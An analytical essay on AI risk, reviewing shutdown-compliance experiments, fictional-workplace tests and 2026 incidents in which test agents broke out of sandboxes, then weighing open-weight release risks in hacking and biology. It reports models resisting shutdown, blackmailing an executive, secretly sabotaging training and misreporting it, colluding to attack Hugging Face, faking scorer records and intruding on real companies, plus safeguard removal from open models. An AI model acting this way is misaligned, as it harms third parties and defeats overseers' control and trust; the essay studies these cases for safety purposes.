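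An accident that killed 10,000 people would be better than even a one-in-800,000 chance of extinction if it reliably ended the danger, but accidents don't reliably do that. A climber with a broken ankle has to stop, whereas AI companies could repair the fault and resume development. Vredenburgh adds that accumulative risks may give no useful warning, since a fragile system can absorb every shock until the one that breaks it. She also objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose, hoping for a galvanising accident, would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, and that they want people to be ready to push for a ban when one happens.

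The climbing argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it applies only to measures that let AI become more powerful before it fails. It doesn't apply to a pause, which keeps AI at its current level of power. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research, or restrictions on hardware, as possible consequences of taking the argument seriously. Amodei's proposal to block stronger models until safety catches up falls between a pause and the measures the argument covers. It limits AI's power if the required tests can detect a dangerous model, but if they can't, passing them only gives a company permission to build more powerful models.

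## How AI systems have behaved in tests and incidents

An agent that ignores an order to stop could have any of three motives. It may be pursuing its task without restraint and treating the order as an obstacle. It may be seeking power as a means, because continuing to run or gaining more access would help it reach its goal. Or it may value survival for its own sake, whatever its task is.

An agent that pursues its goal recklessly can look from outside like one that seeks power, but it breaks only what blocks its next step. A power-seeking agent also collects access or resources that it doesn't need yet. Instrumental convergence predicts some power-seeking, as well as resistance to shutdown while the agent still has something to do. If the agent's goal ends with the task, the theory predicts no resistance once the task is done, whereas an agent that valued survival for its own sake would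 keep resisting.

### Telling current models to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop order partway through recordings of AI agents at work and noted what each of seven current models did next. The recordings came from a benchmark of real software bugs, a benchmark of command-line jobs, and conversations between developers and a coding agent. The study tested each model on 50 tasks from each source, with six wordings of the order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials.

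The agent could stop, ask to postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the order to stop came from its operator. The signature matters because a well-designed agent should ignore commands that an attacker has slipped into a file or web page, and a sudden order to stop can look just like one of these.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the trials with software bugs, 1.4% of those with developer conversations and 3.6% of those with command-line jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of each kind of trial, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, failed in 11.7% of those with command-line jobs. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice that staying on is useful. In these trials, two of the most capable models complied most often, though they may have noticed that staying on was useful and complied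 anyway because their developers had trained them to.

Some agents confirmed that the shutdown order was genuine and still didn't stop. Kimi K3 checked one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Across the three sources, agents put the task first in 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses. On the command-line jobs, the most common reason was suspicion of the order, at 39%. On the software bugs, about half the responses gave no reason. None of the named categories was a wish to survive, although a catch-all category covered 8% to 17% of responses. A model's stated reason also may not be its real one.

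Non-compliance was lowest when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is what we would expect if the agents were trying to finish their tasks, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But the cancellation message was also the only one that didn't tell the agent to stop, so it may have been easier to comply with.

Biyani and colleagues also sent the same messages as plain text, with no signature to check. On the command-line jobs, non-compliance rose to 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23% for Fable 5, and most of the agents that did not comply carried on without comment. When the researchers hid fake orders in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. Some of Fable's non-compliance with the plain-text messages was therefore probably healthy suspicion, and a high refusal rate is weak evidence of motive unless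 the agent can tell who is giving the order.

The test also covers only shutdown orders that the agent has already received, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score. And every agent was working on a goal from its instructions, so the results don't show how a model would behave if training had accidentally given it a goal of its own.

In another 2026 experiment, researchers at two University of California campuses asked seven models to complete a task that would cause another AI model to be shut down. All seven took steps to save the other model, and the methods included deception and disabling shutdown mechanisms, according to Fortune (2026). A drive to complete the task can't explain this, because saving the other model meant going against the task. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict it either, unless the models expected the other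 one to be useful to them later. They may have learned from human writing to protect their companions.

### The 2025 shutdown experiments

Much of the public argument about shutdown still goes back to a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that switched the model off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials, and the highest rate of resistance was 97%, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

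*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models in Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

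Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models behaved this way because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they describe building a close copy of the experiment and running it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with different versions of the prompt, 1,000 times each.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
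|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The order to shut down comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. It counted a model as non-compliant if it looked at a few files before allowing the shutdown, which partly explains the 7%. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, out of 500 each. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was itself a puzzle to solve.

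These results are strong evidence against a drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced replacement. They don't rule out a weak or rare one. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate a company running a million agents a day would see 3,000 failures daily. Some resistance also remained when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts, so the exact wording matters more than it should.

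The results are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. In the comments on the post, one critic pointed out that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing exactly what the theory describes. One of the researchers replied that he thought the experiment showed only a narrow version, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and not a general tendency that training might instil. The critic didn't see what the general version would add, since a model that thought harder would find the same reasoning useful for more and more tasks.

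The critic is right about the theory, which requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, as in Russell's example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Gemini's full compliance after finishing its task also supports LeCun's reply to Russell that the robot has no reason to resist shutdown once it has delivered the coffee. Palisade's researchers think the models were mainly trying to complete the task, so the two groups agree on more than the headlines suggested.

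Thorstad doubts that any of this bears on catastrophe. The models had no opportunity to do serious harm, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4. These objections are fair, but clear instructions solve the problem only when somebody has foreseen the conflict, and a person who leaves an agent to work for two days will not foresee every conflict it meets.

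### Invented workplaces

Other researchers give a model a fictional job and arrange a clash between its instructions and something else it seems to care about. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a research project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model in a way that Gemini believes will remove that model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. Gemini has objected twice, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post.

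In the transcript Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini reasons that the team would restart a cancelled job, so it has to "intervene subtly". It secretly makes the training step do nothing, then reports that the run succeeded. It admits what it did only when the project leader asks pointed questions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten never hid one in 200 runs, though many openly blocked or altered the work without permission.

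Instrumental convergence predicts that a model with an aim its supervisors oppose will hide what it is doing if open resistance would fail. Gemini reasoned this way. But its aim was neither power nor its own survival, and much of that aim came from the scenario, which included two months of invented history in which Gemini was already the project's dissenter. The model may therefore have been continuing a story. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also remarked that it might be in a test, though it hid its sabotage at about the same rate in the other eight.

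The same researchers also found the opposite failure. GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing start-up conceal a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run of that scenario, it secretly warned the investors. An agent that does whatever the user wants is dangerous in a different way from one that pursues its own aims, and training against either fault could easily make the other worse.

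This work follows a 2025 Anthropic study that put 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals did not conflict with the company's. This is probably the best evidence so far that models value survival, although the scenario left them few other ways to act.

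Anthropic also compared runs by whether Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real or a test. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, they will look safer in tests than they are. However, Anthropic did not randomly assign what the model believed, and a model already inclined to refuse might have been more likely to call the scenario a test.

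These rates describe models that their makers have since replaced. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. They also warn against using their newer figures to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working on. A model may have a low rate just because nobody found a scenario in which it often fails.

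### Lessons from ape language

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had already criticised this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers grew fond of their animals, collected striking anecdotes and read human meaning into them. Much of that evidence did not hold up under stricter study. Summerfield and colleagues thought researchers studying scheming by AI systems were making similar mistakes by attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdote and description, and lacking a clear theory of what they were testing.

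The criticism fits the Gemini transcript fairly well. The the story was chosen because it is vivid, and it is easy to use words such as "dissenter" when retelling it. *ShutdownMod* is less open to the criticism because it fixed its wordings in advance and reported every trial, but it did not state beforehand which results would count for or against a given motive. Google DeepMind's control, in which the order arrived after the task was done, is closer to what the critics were asking for.

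A single anecdote can still show that something is possible. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies several times, whatever one concludes about their motives.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The instructions said that any other route would count as a failure. The people who made the exercises estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

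OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, where they reached private database records and code. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

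Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't use this method, because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI was running no such check, so the method would have earned them full marks immediately. Instead, they spent several days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

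METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
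| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are the clearest case so far of AI systems seeking power as a means to other goals. Many joined without a definite idea of how access to Hugging Face would help, because something useful might turn up. The group also gained wider internet access and administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and shared what it gained. An agent focused only on its next step would have had little reason to do this.

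Several of the group's projects depended on agents volunteering for experiments that would probably wreck their own runs, which fits badly with the idea that they valued survival. Other agents pressed them to volunteer, and one that still had a large budget left concluded that its own prospects were close to nil: "Sacrifice rational." These agents were also giving up their own tasks, so devotion to the task doesn't fully explain their conduct either. Some thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had less to lose than it seems. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

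METR found no agent that believed the attack was part of its assignment. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents tried to deceive automated systems more than people. At least a fifth showed an interest in altering the records of their work to deceive the automatic scorer, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, all in small trials. The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people, although some gave malicious files innocent-looking descriptions.

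All these findings depend partly on an AI model that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read most of them. The investigators found that it made mistakes and sided with the agents too readily. They found no case of it lying but could not rule that out, and they had no time to check the table's categories in detail.

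The attack injured nobody, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

### Intrusions by Claude and other models

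On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January. Each model was doing an exercise much like OpenAI's, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They did say the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open.

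- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software site. Fifteen systems installed it, all of them apparently run by security firms that examine new packages, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, attacked unrelated systems nearby and stopped when it recognised a real company.
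- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first described the disclosed cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated. It changed its mind after testing that belief by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and faulted it for biased reasoning and recklessness.

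The company then replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. A reminder of which systems were in bounds made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. When Anthropic stated that the target was on the real internet, the model always gave up its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

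The replays with the internal research model give more evidence about motive. Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In every replay, it did so within four turns of losing its target. An agent trying to keep running or keep its access would have had a reason to ignore the offer. This model seems to have attacked other people's systems because it had no permitted way to give up on its task.

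At one point, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, which it needed to publish the package. This is instrumental reasoning of the kind Omohundro described, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the cases. It also found no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence.

However, Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would also have missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. A model can mislead the people overseeing it without intending to. Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

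In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

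### Leaky sandboxes or misaligned agents

Constantin reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents and considers them "totally preventable". LeCun thinks the agents did as they were asked in badly built sandboxes (closed test environments).

He is largely right about the sandboxes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. OpenAI had a warning. Heavy traffic from its agents caused an outage on 4 July, and the company replaced the affected system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were leaving each other messages again.

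He is wrong about OpenAI's instructions, which excluded every route except the specified flaw. The agents also knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. His description fits Anthropic's incidents better, because those prompts set no limits. Even so, no one would read an exercise about a fictional company as permission to attack real ones. And there was no leak to blame in the UK case. If agents behave acceptably only inside a perfect sandbox, they are not ready for ordinary work, in which people deliberately give them internet access.

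Amodei calls OpenAI's agents a "fanatically devoted collective". His warning about a more capable swarm doesn't depend on the agents wanting power or survival for themselves, which strengthens it, since there is little sign that they did. It does assume that misalignment stays roughly constant as capability grows. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replication gives some reason to hope that misalignment will decrease instead, but 30% would be a terrible figure for a much more capable model.

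It is less clear that agents like these would try to take over the internet, which is what Amodei fears most. They were trying to pass a test, and they focused less on Hugging Face as their search for clues about the scorer turned up little. An agent with a larger and longer task would have more use for a network of hijacked computers. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on the tasks people give agents as well as on the agents' character.

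Anthropic attributes its own four incidents to known faults that had worse consequences than it had expected, and sees no new kind of misalignment in them. That explanation seems right for an agent working alone, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's swarm, in which agents recruited one another, divided up the work and gave up their own runs for the group.

### Telling the motives apart

There is strong evidence that some AI systems pursue tasks without restraint, from the maths problems, several of the *ShutdownMod* trials and all the incidents that investigators have examined closely. There is weaker evidence that they seek power as a means to an end, mostly from the Hugging Face attack. There is very little evidence that they value survival itself, beyond the 2025 blackmail scenarios. In terms of Thorstad's three claims, some agents now pursue power, but none has pursued it to a degree that would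 threaten humanity.

The lack of a survival drive is only mildly reassuring, because the argument from instrumental convergence never relied on one. Defenders and critics both need to know whether agents gather power beyond what the task in hand requires, and none of the experiments so far was designed to find out. One that was would have to vary the agent's situation so that the three motives lead to different behaviour:

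| Situation | Unrestrained pursuit of the task | Power as a means | Survival for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown before the task is finished | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown, but another agent will finish the task equally well | May resist, if it is set on doing the work itself | Complies | Resists |
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| A chance to gain access that the task doesn't yet require | Ignores it | Takes it | Takes it if it would help the agent to survive |

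Most existing tests cover only the top row, where every motive would lead to the same behavior. Google DeepMind tested shutdown after the task. Experimenters could fairly easily extend a method like *ShutdownMod* to include handing the work to another agent and offering spare access. They would have to make the order's authority clear, state their predictions in advance and report every scenario they tried. Those steps would answer most of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

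They would also need to know that the test could detect a survival drive if one existed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) suggests a way to check. It describes models that were deliberately trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 scenarios about shutdown and replacement, with a judge scoring each from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued plainly for its survival, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A reassuring result from a shutdown test is very weak evidence if the test can't distinguish models like these from ordinary ones.

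Making tests realistic is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI judges to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each of their transcripts was to be an evaluation. Benchmark tasks averaged 0.95 or more, so they were easy to recognise as tests. Tests built on real developers' conversations averaged 0.79, about the same as genuine conversations from ordinary use.

A harder problem is that an agent, like Bostrom's pi-calculator, may comply only because it expects resistance to fail. To learn anything about such an agent, experimenters would have to put it in a situation where it seemed to have a good chance of misbehaving without being stopped. The companies whose test environments leaked in 2026 had done this by accident.

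## Whether open weights add to the danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems, so the company could shut them down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the people running copies of the model can shut those copies down, and some of those people may be causing the trouble. How much this adds to the danger depends on what people could already do without the model, and the answer has changed a good deal since 2024.

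### What a developer gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw a downloaded copy. Restricting who may download the weights doesn't help much, because the restrictions are hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's experience with its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as an example.

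The safeguards inside a model are also fragile. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to a large version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Safety tests on the original model are therefore poor evidence about the modified copies that people may run. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a hosted model, using a service that lets customers retrain it, but the provider of a hosted model can notice this and cut the customer off.

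The loss of control also matters when nobody intends any harm. For example, the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B sometimes failed to stop in the *ShutdownMod* trials. Its developer can train a better version but can't make anyone replace the old one.

### The extra risk

None of this does much harm if the model can't do anything dangerous that people couldn't do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Their framework has six steps:

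1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this risk already exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with web searches, older software or closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses a model to find flaws in software. Hackers already had automatic tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders ran similar tools on their own software, paid outsiders to report flaws, and put several layers of protection around their systems. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for such an attack. They also expected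 AI to help defenders, who have better access to their own systems, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

The framework doesn't always favour openness. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six might still have been right, but they hadn't shown on their own that open models made things worse.

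The US government took a similar view. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain recount. It recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and to respond as models improved, so it clearly expected to revisit its judgement about the models of 2024.

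Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover, which they considered speculative. In reaching their conclusion about hacking, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

### Hacking with the open models of 2026

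That assumption looks much weaker now. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months earlier.

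AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but complied after a few retries.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

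In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before its developer published the weights. They released their findings as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But in 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best models in the comparison did so in an average of 20.

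Kimi K3 completed one simulated attack on a company network. However, the testers had deliberately built a way through, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Repeating the six steps with these results gives a less reassuring answer than in 2024. Skilled hackers could already break into weakly defended networks. An open model may let less skilled people attempt the same thing cheaply and repeatedly, with no provider monitoring them. On the evidence so far, it adds much less risk for well-defended targets. The usual defences still help, but they need staff, so small businesses and local hospitals probably bear most of the extra risk.

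### Novices in a laboratory

Suppose someone with almost no laboratory experience wants to make a known virus from its genetic sequence. Scientific papers and instructional videos are already online. The existing defences are mostly physical. The person needs equipment, materials and manual skill, and many companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. The marginal risk from a model depends on how much further it would get this person than the internet alone.

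In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

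Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

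This is reassuring, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

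Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. But people may learn to use the models better, and the models are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

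The novices in the laboratory used closed models without safety filters, a fair stand-in for models anyone can download. Those closed models were also weaker than today's open models. CAISI put the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, an open model, at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

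The marginal risk in biology was therefore probably modest in mid-2025. It is probably higher now, but nobody can work out how much higher from these studies. The fifth step, ease of defence, also counts against openness here if Amodei is right that a defence against a new virus could take years.

### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers often judge an open model by how many dangerous requests it refuses, which is a poor guide if somebody can remove the refusals. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of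 computing.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

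Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and OpenAI released it. They had retrained gpt-oss for the comparison but hadn't retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. Testing a retrained model is a much better way to assess risk than counting refusals, and other developers could do the same.

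However, a developer can easily show a small marginal risk by comparing its model with the last open model that somebody else released. If each new model made an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, 15 releases would double the chance of success, and every developer could truthfully report that it had added very little risk. This is Vredenburgh's problem of whether to judge one model or the whole series. Wallace and colleagues recognise it and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. A developer could do that by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

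### Leaving the knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try not to teach it the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats, removing about 5% to 9% of the text, depending on the filter and the stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training and did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

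The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards for open models had consistently failed within several hundred steps. This is the most encouraging result so far for combining openness with safety in biology.

Filtering has important limits. The filtered models could still use the removed information when somebody supplied it, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every combination of attacks. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter had removed. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to help somebody in a laboratory. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a well-funded group could try much harder.

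Partial filtering of training data may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on the full amount. Filtering is harder to imagine for hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want a model to have.

### How far behind are open models?

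Even if one company keeps its weights private, another may soon publish a model that is just as capable. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore an estimate of how long restricting weights delays open access to a given level of capability.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. It counts the days between a closed model achieving a score and an open model reaching the same score. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking alone, based on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Firefox maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

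| Date of estimate | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (AISI) | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 (Mozilla) | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 (Barry) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 (Raschka) | Benchmark scores | 3–6 months |

The estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which could make the lag look shorter than it is.

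Some open models are also too large for most people to run. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips, and the best open models that fit on a single chip or server are much further behind the frontier. A criminal could rent the hardware, but then the hosting company could notice. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor use. That would restore some of the control developers lose when they publish the weights, though less as smaller models improve.

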